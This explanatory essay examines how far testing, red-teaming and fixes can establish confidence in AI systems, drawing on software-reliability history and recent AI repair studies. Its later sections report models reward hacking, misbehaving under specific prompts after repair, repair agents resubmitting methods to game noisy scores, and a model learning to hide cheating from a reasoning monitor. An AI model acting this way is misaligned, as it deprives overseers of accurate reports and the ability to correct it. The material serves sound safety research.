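# Confidence in AI systems after bug fixing: the limits of testing and red-teaming

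## What does it mean to test, fix and trust an AI system?

Developers of AI systems, like other software developers, find a system's faults mostly by trying it. They give it tasks, look for things it should not have done, change something so that it stops doing them, and try again. A system has usually been through many such rounds by the time it reaches the public, and its developer can list the problems found and corrected. Programmers were already arguing in the 1960s about how much confidence such a list deserves. Much of their vocabulary carries over to AI, but some of their remedies do not, because nobody writes a trained model line by line.

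### Faults and failures

This section takes its vocabulary from dependability engineering, the field that deals with systems whose breakdown can kill people or cost a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out the field's standard terms in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A failure occurs when a system departs from its specified behaviour, or from behaviour that people implicitly expect of it. A fault is the cause of a failure, such as a design mistake. An error is the intermediate step, a wrong value inside the system, which a well-designed system may catch before it does harm.

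Suppose one line of a hotel's booking program sets the length of February to 28 days in every year. That line is the fault, and it is always present. Nobody notices it for years, until a guest tries to book a room for 29 February 2028 and the program rejects the booking. That rejection is a failure, and the same fault causes one for every guest who tries to book that night.

Judging whether a chatbot has failed depends mostly on the "implicitly expected" half of the definition, because no document lists the right reply to every possible message. People can therefore disagree about whether a given reply was a failure. The fault may also lie outside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many disasters in complex systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, involved components that worked as required but interacted in ways nobody had foreseen.

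A test puts the system in a chosen situation and compares what it does with what it should do. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or by other AI models, for situations that make the system fail. The name comes from American military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy. It reached AI through cybersecurity, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. AI developers use the term loosely, and participants in a workshop that CSET held in December 2024 acknowledged that the practice had no agreed best methods. Red-teaming only tries to measure how secure a system is, as CSET points out, so any improvement has to come from the fix.

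A fix is any change a developer makes to stop a known failure, and the test-and-fix cycle is repeated rounds of testing and fixing. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, describe this cycle for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. They then adapt it to human preferences. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on those. People also rank alternative answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score answers that no person has seen. Further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Red-teamers then look for prompts that still produce harmful answers, and the developers repeat the preference training on those prompts. They may repeat this cycle several times, both before and after release.

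### Fixing code and fixing a trained model

The programmer who hears about the refused guest can open the file, find the line about February and see why the booking failed. Suppose she changes it so that every year divisible by four has a 29 February. Because she can read the cause, she can reason about cases she has never tried. The year 2032 will work for the same reason as 2028, and July bookings do not use that line. If she is careful, she will also see that 2100 is divisible by four but is not a leap year, so her fix gets wrong a year that the old line handled correctly.

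At a 1969 NATO conference on software, R. M. Needham warned that a person who fixes a bug without understanding much of the system risks a change that is "locally right but globally wrong" (Buxton and Randell, 1970, *Software Engineering Techniques*). Ordinary code is not always easy to repair, but the causes of its bugs are written down somewhere, and a competent person with enough time can usually find them.

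A trained model has no line of code for a particular behaviour that a developer could correct. Its behaviour comes from numbers, often billions of them, which training adjusted little by little until the outputs improved. Bloomfield and Rushby describe such behaviour as the product of experiment over a limited, if large, set of examples, and they regard the inner workings as opaque to detailed understanding. A developer who sees a bad answer therefore has to change the behaviour indirectly. She can add training examples of the right answer or change what the training rewards. Without changing the model, she can filter its inputs or outputs, or add a standing instruction to the text it receives before each request. She can also change its environment, such as by removing a tool or a network connection.

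A harmless episode at OpenAI shows several of these together. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, uses of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A training signal meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had caused the habit by accidentally rewarding metaphors full of creatures. The habit then spread beyond that personality, according to the summary in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026).

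According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and mentions of goblins increased again in that model, although it never had the Nerdy option. When employees noticed them in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, the company added an instruction to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the model was not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

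Changing the rewards and the data addresses the cause, but it helps only models trained afterwards. The instruction works on GPT-5.5 immediately, but it presumably prevents failures without removing the underlying fault, since OpenAI also published a command for Codex users who want the creatures back. That may be acceptable for goblins, but it is more worrying when the failure is dangerous and somebody may find a situation in which the instruction does not work. This was also an easy case, because anyone could spot the failure by searching for a word and the developer eventually traced the cause.

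Some filters have the advantages of ordinary code. A programmer can read and reason about a rule that blocks any payment above a fixed sum, whatever the model behind it does. Bloomfield and Rushby advise engineers to place little trust in the AI component and to surround it with simpler systems that can stop it. But many filters depend on the meaning of a text or the content of a picture, and developers generally build these with another trained model, which is just as hard to read as the first.

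### Dijkstra's remark

The best-known sentence about testing is the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs," where a bug means a fault. In Buxton and Randell's edited report of the Rome conference, it appears as his reply to another participant, Perlis, who claimed that a number of test cases, properly studied, would exhaust the testing problem. Dijkstra had already put it more strongly, with a "never" and an exclamation mark, in *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969 that the report reprints. The second edition of his *Notes on Structured Programming* contains the same sentence. It and the conference report are both dated April 1970 and seem to be the earliest printed sources. His earlier paper on the subject, *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), does not contain the sentence.

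Dijkstra's argument for the remark matters more for AI than the remark itself, though people usually quote the remark alone. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) described a machine at his university that was documented as able to multiply any two whole numbers of 27 binary digits. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Over its lifetime the machine would carry out practically none of the multiplications it was capable of. Its users still needed every result to be right, since nobody knew in advance which multiplications would come up. Testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases.

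He concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs. One has to look at its structure. He spent the rest of the *Notes* on how to write programs whose structure makes such a demonstration possible.

If Bloomfield and Rushby are right about opacity, developers of trained models mostly can't use that alternative. They are left with testing, which Dijkstra thought hopeless for establishing correctness, and a trained model has far more possible inputs than a multiplier. Spelda and Stritecky compare language models with ordinary programs. Even simple programs have too many possible paths to test, so a reliability figure computed from tests is a prediction from a sample. They see no reason why a sample of a language model's answers should support a firmer conclusion.

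Dijkstra knew that his remark had exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that trying every input can prove a function correct, if there are few enough inputs, and that tests do show the absence of bugs for the inputs they cover. Neither exception helps much with a chatbot. It can receive far too many different messages to test them all, and many language models pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that gave a good answer once may give a bad one later.

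The larger problem with the remark is that it only addresses proof. Someone deciding whether to release a system rarely has proof and has to decide anyway. It matters a good deal whether a fault is 50 per cent likely or 5 per cent likely, and tests can change that estimate.

### Confidence as a probability

Confidence in a system, in this sense, is the probability that some stated claim about it is true. The claim can be that a particular fault is absent. It can also be about frequency, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a harmful behaviour that occurs no more than once in a million demands on the system. A claim about frequency may be true even when a fault is present, if the fault is hardly ever triggered. That claim may become false as more people use the system. Reynolds, another speaker in Rome, observed that obscure bugs become more likely to appear with time and wider use.

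In the simplest case, one test checks for one possible fault. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 systems have the fault, and that the test reveals it in 60 per cent of those systems (the detection rate) and never raises a false alarm. The test then exposes 300 of the faulty systems and misses 200, while all 500 sound systems pass. Of the 700 clean results, meaning tests that found no failure, 200 come from faulty systems. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of the fault from 50 per cent to 200/700, or about 29 per cent.

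If the detection rate is 5 per cent, the same test exposes 25 faulty systems and misses 475. Of the 975 clean results, 475 then come from faulty systems. The developer learns almost nothing from a clean result, because it lowers the probability of a fault only from 50 per cent to about 49.

In general, if *p* is the probability of the fault before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the probability after a clean result is

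*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The table shows the result for a few values.

| Probability of the fault before the test | After a clean result, detection rate 5% | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 28.6% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 78.3% | 31.0% |

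The strength of a result can be expressed more compactly as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. Here "unsafe" means that the fault is present. A clean result has a ratio of 0.4 at the 60 per cent detection rate and 0.95 at the 5 per cent rate. Multiplying the odds of the fault by this ratio gives the updated odds. Even odds times 0.4 gives odds of 0.4 to 1, which is the 29 per cent from before. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Matching one clean result from the stronger test would take 18 from the weaker test, and only if each run had an independent chance of catching the fault. Repeating an identical test on a deterministic program doesn't meet this condition, because every run gives the same result.

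Dijkstra's asymmetry follows from the same arithmetic. In this simple model a sound system never fails the test, so a single failure proves that the fault is there. A clean result only lowers the probability of a fault, and it lowers it to zero only when the detection rate is 100 per cent, as with a multiplier small enough to check completely. A clean result looks the same at every detection rate, so the developer cannot tell from it which column of the table applies.

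### After the fix

So far the calculation has assumed that testing found no failures. The situation is more complicated in the middle of the test-and-fix cycle, when the system has failed a test, a developer has changed it, and it now passes.

She will first want to know whether this failure is gone. For the booking program, she enters 29 February again and checks the result. If the system is a language model, she may have to repeat the same prompt many times, and even a good answer every time shows only that the failure has become rarer on that prompt.

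A developer who fixes one failure also has to look for related ones. The programmer who fixed the bug for 2028, for example, has to consider 2100. OpenAI's instruction names raccoons and pigeons as well as goblins, apparently to cover related failures. In ordinary software, reading the code helps to find these failures, but the developer of a trained model has to guess which situations the model handles similarly, and they may not be the ones that look alike to her.

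The hardest question is what a failure implies about the rest of the system. The fault that caused it might have been one of the last, and then finding it was good news. Or the process that let it in might have let in others, and then confidence in the untested parts ought to fall. Hopkins told the Rome conference that IBM's operating system OS/360 had about 1,000 errors in each release and that the number seemed reasonably constant. He then asked whether it was related to the real number of errors in the system. Buxton and Randell record one direct reply, from Schorr, who thought the number was slowly going up.

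## Under what conditions does finding and fixing failures remove them all?

By Hopkins's figure, every release of OS/360 had about 1,000 errors, even though IBM's programmers were presumably fixing errors all the time. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) proved that repeated testing and fixing will remove every failure on a finite list if three conditions hold, and they put a bound on how long this takes.

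### The three conditions

Majumdar and Chavan write about security, so they count attacks rather than faults. An attack here is one particular situation in which the system does something harmful. It may be a single prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt combined with certain tools. Many attacks may exploit the same fault. Call an attack open while it still works and closed once the system resists it. (For a language model that answers partly at random, "closed" can mean that the attack succeeds less often than some agreed threshold.)

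Testing proceeds in rounds. The discovery condition is that in every round the testers have a probability of at least *e* of finding any given open attack, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The repair condition is that before each new round begins, developers close every attack the testers have found. The retention condition is that a closed attack stays closed.

Now follow one attack. It can stay open through a round only if the testers miss it, which has a probability of at most 1 − *e*. To stay open for *t* rounds it has to escape them *t* times in a row, and the probability of that is at most (1 − *e*)^*t*. The rounds need not be independent, because the limit of 1 − *e* holds whatever came earlier. If there are *N* attacks, the probability that at least one is still open cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. So

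P(something remains after *t* rounds) ≤ *N*(1 − *e*)^*t*.

The sum counts some outcomes twice, such as those in which two attacks are both open, which makes the bound looser but still valid. Since 1 − *e* is less than 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the testers eventually finish with probability 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, the detection rate is 1 per cent per round, and the developer will accept a 5 per cent chance that an attack remains. After 100 rounds the bound is 366, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound drops below 5 per cent after 986 rounds. Majumdar and Chavan also give a simpler formula, ln(*N*/δ)/*e*, where δ is the accepted chance, which gives a slightly more cautious 991 rounds.

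The formula is much more sensitive to *e* than to *N*. Increasing the number of attacks from a thousand to a million would raise the number of rounds to 1,682, which is less than double. Lowering the detection rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would raise it to 99,035. Because *e* has to hold for every attack on the list, its value depends on the attack that is hardest to detect.

The figure for a million attacks is too encouraging, though. If each of a million open attacks has a 1 per cent chance of discovery, testers would find an average of 10,000 in the first round. A team that can try only ten prompts per round would find at most ten, so its average detection rate cannot exceed 1 in 100,000. A longer list of attacks usually means a smaller *e*, unless testing effort grows with it.

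### Fixes that fail and fixes that do not last

Fixes don't have to work every time. If a failed fix does no other damage, the testers will eventually find the attack again and the developers can try another fix. Majumdar and Chavan show that the proof still works if *e* is multiplied by the probability that a fix succeeds. If fixes succeed half the time, *e* in the example falls to 0.005, and 1,981 rounds are enough.

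That probability has to hold for each attack separately. If fixes always work on 500 of the attacks and never on the other 500, their average success rate is also one half, but 500 attacks will never be fixed.

A good fix may also close attacks that nobody has found. Suppose the testers try one of the 1,000 attacks at random in each round. If every fix closes only the attack that prompted it, Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives an average of 7,485 rounds to close them all. If the attacks fall into 100 families of ten, and fixing any member closes its whole family, the average is 519 rounds. Fixes that close whole families are the best hope for a system with more possible attacks than anyone could try one at a time. But a family that testers rarely encounter can stay open for a long time.

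Retention, the condition that closed attacks stay closed, is harder to do without. Suppose that each round of testing has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each open attack, and that later changes to the system give each closed attack only a 1 in 10,000 chance of reopening per round. With 1,000 attacks, the number open settles at about ten, where attacks reopen as fast as the developers close them. More rounds of the same testing will not reduce that number. The developers would have to find attacks faster or make changes that reopen fewer of them.

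A fix can also create a new fault, which worried Needham in 1969. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that most statistical models of software reliability either assumed perfect fixes or averaged out the setbacks from bad ones. They thought this unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards without the fix causing a failure.

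Majumdar and Chavan suggest a partial check on whether fixes last. The developer keeps a growing collection of known attacks and reruns all of them after every update. She also keeps a set of harmless prompts that the system must still accept, since otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass. This shows whether the system still resists the listed attacks, but not whether the protection extends to similar ones. Experiments are needed to find out how often fixes to trained models work and last.

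### Why a falling discovery rate misleads

The discovery condition fails if testers never try the kind of situation where an attack works. It can also fail gradually, as testers lose interest in an area or an attack becomes harder to find. Majumdar and Chavan prove that testing can still find every failure when the detection rate falls, provided that the chances of detection in each future round sum to infinity.

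Suppose the chance of finding a certain attack is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. The probability that it is still open after *n* rounds is 1/(*n* + 1), which falls to zero. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability never falls below one half. Every round in both cases has some chance of finding the attack, so to be sure of eventually finding it, a red team must not only be able to find it but also keep looking in the right area often enough.

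Even constant detection rates can be misleading if they differ greatly between faults. Suppose a system has 110 faults. In each round, testers find each of 100 easy faults with probability 0.1 and each of ten hard faults with probability 0.0001, and the developers fix everything found, perfectly and permanently. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Rounds completed | Easy faults left | Hard faults left | Finds expected in the next round |
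|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 9.99 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.95 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 9.90 | 0.001 |

After 50 rounds, the expected number of faults found per round has fallen by about 99.5 per cent, to 0.05, but about 10.5 faults remain, nearly all of them hard ones. A developer who watched the number found fall by a tenth each round might reasonably infer that each remaining fault has a one in ten chance of being found in the next round, and therefore that only about half a fault is left. To be 95 per cent sure of removing the hard faults as well, she would need about 53,000 rounds.

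Her data are accurate, but nearly all the faults she found were easy to detect. The trend therefore shows how quickly the easy faults are running out and provides almost no information about the others. Because testing tends to remove the easy faults first, those that remain are harder for the same tests to detect.

Littlewood and Strigini describe this process in ordinary software. Programmers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix improves reliability by less. Their example is a military-style command and control system under test. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable by this measure.

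Whether the remaining faults matter depends on how people use the system. If the test rounds resemble real use, the ten hard faults together cause about one failure per 1,000 rounds' worth of use. The system still has faults, but it has become far more reliable, and many developers would be right to release it.

Testing may not resemble ordinary use, however. Suppose the testers mostly type short questions, while customers paste in long contracts, and the ten hard faults concern long documents. Each fault might then cause a failure on one day in 100 of ordinary use. Together they would cause about one failure every ten days, even though the tests had almost stopped finding anything. Littlewood and Strigini warned that predictions from testing hold only if the test cases are statistically representative of operational use, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment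 to another. An attacker makes the mismatch worse, because she can look for faults the tests missed.

### Adams's study of IBM software

The ten hard faults are invented, but real programs have many like them. Edward Adams published the best-known evidence in 1984. He analysed design errors that IBM's customers had reported between 1975 and 1980, according to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005). *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his data for nine major products and groups the faults by how long a single user would expect to run the product between failures caused by a given fault.

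| Average time between failures, for one user | Share of the faults | Share of the failures a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups contain 61.6 per cent of the faults but cause only 2.9 per cent of the failures, while the two most frequent groups contain 1.4 per cent of the faults and cause 53.7 per cent of the failures. The pattern hardly varied between the nine products, and the rarest group contained between 31 and 35 per cent of the faults in each.

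Customers could report failures this rare only because there were so many customers. If 5,000 sites run a program for a year, on average one of them will encounter a given fault from the top row. The study could include only faults that some customer had already encountered, so it probably understates the share of very rare ones.

Cobb and Mills were promoting Cleanroom, a development method in which testers draw their tests at random from the expected pattern of use. They used Adams's data to argue against coverage testing, in which testers try to exercise every path through a program and so spend much of their effort on faults that few users will ever meet. They calculated that tests modelled on use were 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures. Their argument is good if the aim is to have fewer failures, but a tester who follows it will leave most of the rare faults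 in place.

Ladkin concluded, more pessimistically, that testing could find the faults behind at most two-thirds of a program's failures. He seems to have treated a third of the faults as causing a third of the failures. But in Cobb and Mills's table, the third of faults that cause failures least often account for less than 1 per cent of all failures.

Still, counting failures gives a misspelt error message the same weight as a crash that kills someone. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, cite the usual requirement that an airliner's flight-control software have a probability of catastrophic failure of no more than one in a billion per hour. A fault that causes a catastrophic failure once in 5,000 years of operation produces more than 20 times that failure rate. The number of users also matters. If a chatbot fails dangerously in one conversation in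 a million, and its users hold 100 million conversations a day, it will fail dangerously about 100 times a day.

### When new attacks keep arriving

So far the list of possible attacks has been fixed, but in practice developers add to it when they give a model new abilities. A model that can read longer documents can meet attacks that were too long for a shorter input, and a model with a new tool can misuse that tool. Majumdar and Chavan therefore let the list grow without limit. They keep the repair and retention conditions, and assume that each attack, once it becomes possible, has a fixed chance of being discovered in every round. That chance may be much smaller for some attacks than for others.

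Under these assumptions, developers eventually close every attack, but there may never be a time when all attacks are closed. Suppose one new attack becomes possible in each round and testers find each open attack with probability 0.01 per round. Each attack then stays open for about 100 rounds on average, and none stays open forever, but the number open at once rises to about 100 and stays there. Attackers can use any attack that is open today, so users remain at risk even though each attack will eventually be closed.

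If the developer freezes the system's capabilities, the list becomes finite again and the original theorem applies. A team that adds features faster than it can test them is worse off than the team in the example, because its number of open attacks will keep growing.

### Can any set of guardrails be complete?

Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, claims in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can, even in principle, block every prompt it should block. Guardrails are the filters, rules and other controls that enforce a developer's policy on what the system may be asked to do. Vassilev treats them as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only when someone supplies a proof it can verify.

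His proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since infinitely many prompts are forbidden, the statement must be true of infinitely many of them.

Suppose the checker could verify one of these statements. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, then prints the prompt that proof is about. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n*, the program is far shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify any of these true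 statements.

Vassilev's proof does not establish his conclusion that, for any policy, some adversarial prompt will evade it. The checker cannot verify a certain fact about the length of programs, but a filter can block a prompt without verifying that fact. For example, a filter that rejects every message cannot verify it either, yet no prompt gets past that filter. Such a filter would be useless because it also blocks harmless prompts, but Vassilev's proof does not use the requirement that harmless prompts get through, which any proof of his conclusion would need.

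His informal argument is more persuasive. A historian, a student of cryptography or a thief might ask how people break the encryption that banks use, and the wording may not reveal which of them is asking. Any finite set of rules has to sort ambiguous requests like this one into allowed and disallowed, and people can rephrase a request in endless ways.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a related argument about AGI, a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities. It relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This rules out a universal safety checker, but it leaves open whether a developer could verify one particular system, especially one she had designed to be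 verified, as Dijkstra recommended for ordinary programs.

Majumdar and Chavan accept Vassilev's result but point out that it concerns a fixed defence, whereas real developers update theirs. If a developer faces an endless numbered list of attacks and closes the first in round one, the second in round two, and so on, her defence is incomplete in every round, as Vassilev claims, but no attack on the list stays open forever. Vassilev largely agrees in practice. He concedes that new rules make the attacker's task harder, because prompts that worked against the old policy may not work against the new one, and he recommends searching for such prompts in advance.

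They differ more over finite lists. Vassilev extends his claim to real systems, which accept inputs only up to a maximum length. But on a finite list, a developer who eventually closes every attack has a complete defence from then on. Majumdar and Chavan conclude that at least one of the developer's defences must fall outside any class whose members are all incomplete on that list. Vassilev's practical objection still holds, because there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. The finite theorem doesn't require trying every input, but it does require a positive chance of finding each open attack, and testers cannot measure that chance for an attack they have never found. Majumdar and Chavan note that more varied testing does not establish such a chance.

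If a system always has some attack open, the question becomes whether the attacker or the defender will find it first. If both search at the same rate, each is equally likely to find it first. The defender can search faster, or she can repair faster after a break-in so that the attacker gains less from it. In a game where the defender commits her budget first and the attacker then decides how hard to search, an attack stops being worthwhile once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by her repair rate reaches a threshold. That threshold depends on the attacker's costs and likely gains.

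In one numerical example, with costs chosen only for illustration, the probability of a break-in was 0.58 whether the defender paid for discovery alone or for faster repair as well. But faster repair cut the expected time the attacker spent inside from 0.58 to 0.25 units. This reduction helps when harm grows with time, as when an intruder copies files one by one, but helps much less when the first successful attack does all the damage.

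## What does a fix change in a trained model?

Majumdar and Chavan's theorem assumes that developers can block an attack and keep it blocked. Neither is certain with a trained model, because retraining it on one failure changes parameters that also produce the rest of its behaviour.

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer's home address to anyone who claims to be a courier. The developer writes 500 examples of the right refusal, trains the chatbot on them and finds that it now refuses. The training may have removed the cause, so that the chatbot keeps addresses private whoever asks. It may have stopped only the courier version of the failure, so that a caller who claims to be a florist still gets the address. It may have moved the failure, so that the chatbot refuses in conversation but starts copying the address into an order summary that strangers can open. Or it may have broken something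 else, so that customers can no longer check which address the shop holds for them. The courier test has the same result in all four cases, and a single fix can have several of these effects at once.

### Repairs that reach beyond the known failures

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to find and repair faults in both the language model and the reward model, which scores answers during preference training. They suspected that the reward model was causing some of the language model's faults. If it gives high scores to some kinds of harmful answer, training will keep encouraging those answers however many bad examples red-teamers collect.

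The language model was small, with 1.7 billion parameters. Another model wrote harmful requests by combining a topic, a claimed identity, a task and a pretext, and the search favoured elements that had already worked. A third model graded the answers for harm. In nine hours the search produced 4,000 examples, and 63.5 per cent of its attempts exposed a weakness. Liang and colleagues then retrained the reward model on cases it had misjudged and used it to retrain the language model, which took another four hours. When they attacked the repaired system, 4.3 per cent of attempts exposed a weakness.

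They describe this only as a second round of red-teaming, which suggests that they ran the same search again. That makes the two percentages comparable, but a search built from the same topics and pretexts can reveal little about other kinds of requests. If the search also still favored the requests that had worked against the original model, most of its attempts would have fallen in the areas that the fix had just covered.

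Better evidence comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) written by other researchers. The share of safe answers rose from 75 to 95 per cent on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 79 to 97 per cent on StrongReject, a similar collection. So the repair also improved answers to many prompts that the search had not generated. Repairing the reward model seems to have helped too. With both repairs and 2,000 examples, the HarmBench figure was 91 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when only the language model was retrained, on 3,000 successful prompts. But the search covered only single text messages. Liang and colleagues say that it may miss failures in long conversations, and they did not design it to protect against some well-known types of attack.

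Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to make the repairs. Teams of five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures one at a time, including deception, leaks of personal information and sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees. An agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on every benchmark.

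The agents never saw the test questions. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also held back an extra benchmark that they never mentioned to the agents. The model treated with the agents' top-scoring method did better than the untreated model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Another AI model also tried to provoke the failure in conversations of up to five turns, and the chosen repair reduced it in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

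When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalise. The shop's developer did something similar with her 500 courier examples. Several benchmarks that test for the same failure in different ways make it harder for a training method to score well by changing only one form of that failure.

Most of these fixes reduced the failure without eliminating it. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect one. Luck also inflated the winning scores somewhat, because they were the best of about 150 noisy measurements for each failure. Of 1,601 attempted repairs, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. This is like a developer rerunning an unreliable test until it passes,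 which does not show that the bug is fixed.

All ten failures already had benchmarks, so the agents could tell whether a repair had worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that where success is harder to judge, automated research could produce a convincing solution with a serious error that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work.

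### Failures that remain outside the tests

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, deliberately created a fault in a model, repaired it, and then looked for it in places that the usual tests do not cover. They started from an odd effect that Betley and others had reported in 2025 after fine-tuning models, which means training finished models further on a smaller set of examples. A chatbot fine-tuned to write code with security holes, without disclosing them, also begins to lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with what the developers want.

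Dubiński and colleagues produced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and then fine-tuned the model on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They tested it with eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers. They then asked the same questions with a standing instruction to format each answer like code. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41 per cent, while the original GPT-4o gave none under that instruction.

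That tenfold difference comes from a small number of answers. Across the three trained copies, about ten answers in 2,400 (0.41 per cent) were misaligned with the instruction, against about one without it. Another proposed remedy, diluting the bad examples with good ones in a single round of training, gave a more striking result. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, the resulting GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in the ordinary test, but 25 per cent of the time with the instruction about code.

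A developer who used only the ordinary test would have concluded that both remedies worked, although one left the model far more dangerous than the other. She would also have had little reason to suspect code in particular unless she knew what was in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the bad training creates a general tendency to misbehave as well as tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that the remedies reduce the general tendency without fully erasing the others.

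Anthropic found a similar gap in training much closer to that of a commercial model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. The models also began to misbehave in other ways. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, safety training on chat-like prompts reduced the misbehaviour to zero in chat-like tests. In agentic tests, where a model uses tools to carry out a task, as much as 70 per cent of it remained in the worst case, though the average was presumably lower. It would be a serious mistake to release such a model as a programming assistant because it had behaved well in conversation.

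### Failures that move or become harder to see

In those experiments the failure survived in contexts the fix had not reached, generally at a lower rate than before. A fix can also make a failure more frequent elsewhere, as Dubiński and colleagues found when they tried inoculation prompting. In this technique, developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look like something the user asked for. They hope the model will then misbehave only when it receives that instruction, which nobody will give it after release.

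The researchers tested the fix on a data set that led GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, to give its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers to questions in a certain format. They added an instruction about adopting an unexpected character in role-play and trained ten copies. Seven of these gave the name in at most 1 per cent of answers. But when the test included the training instruction, the rate was close to 100 per cent, about three times the rate without the fix. Some copies also gave the name often when the instruction told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

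The wording of the inoculation instruction made a large difference. With a different instruction, the failure disappeared from every copy and returned only under prompts very close to that instruction. The technique also worked better for MacDiarmid and colleagues, cutting misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in their training. However, they did not test with the training instruction in the prompt, which was the condition that brought the failure back most strongly for Dubiński and colleagues.

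A fix can also leave a failure in place but remove the sign developers used to recognise it. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can have a second model check this text for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on programming tasks and lowered its reward whenever such a monitor flagged cheating. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty. But the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating, because the written reasoning no longer mentioned it.

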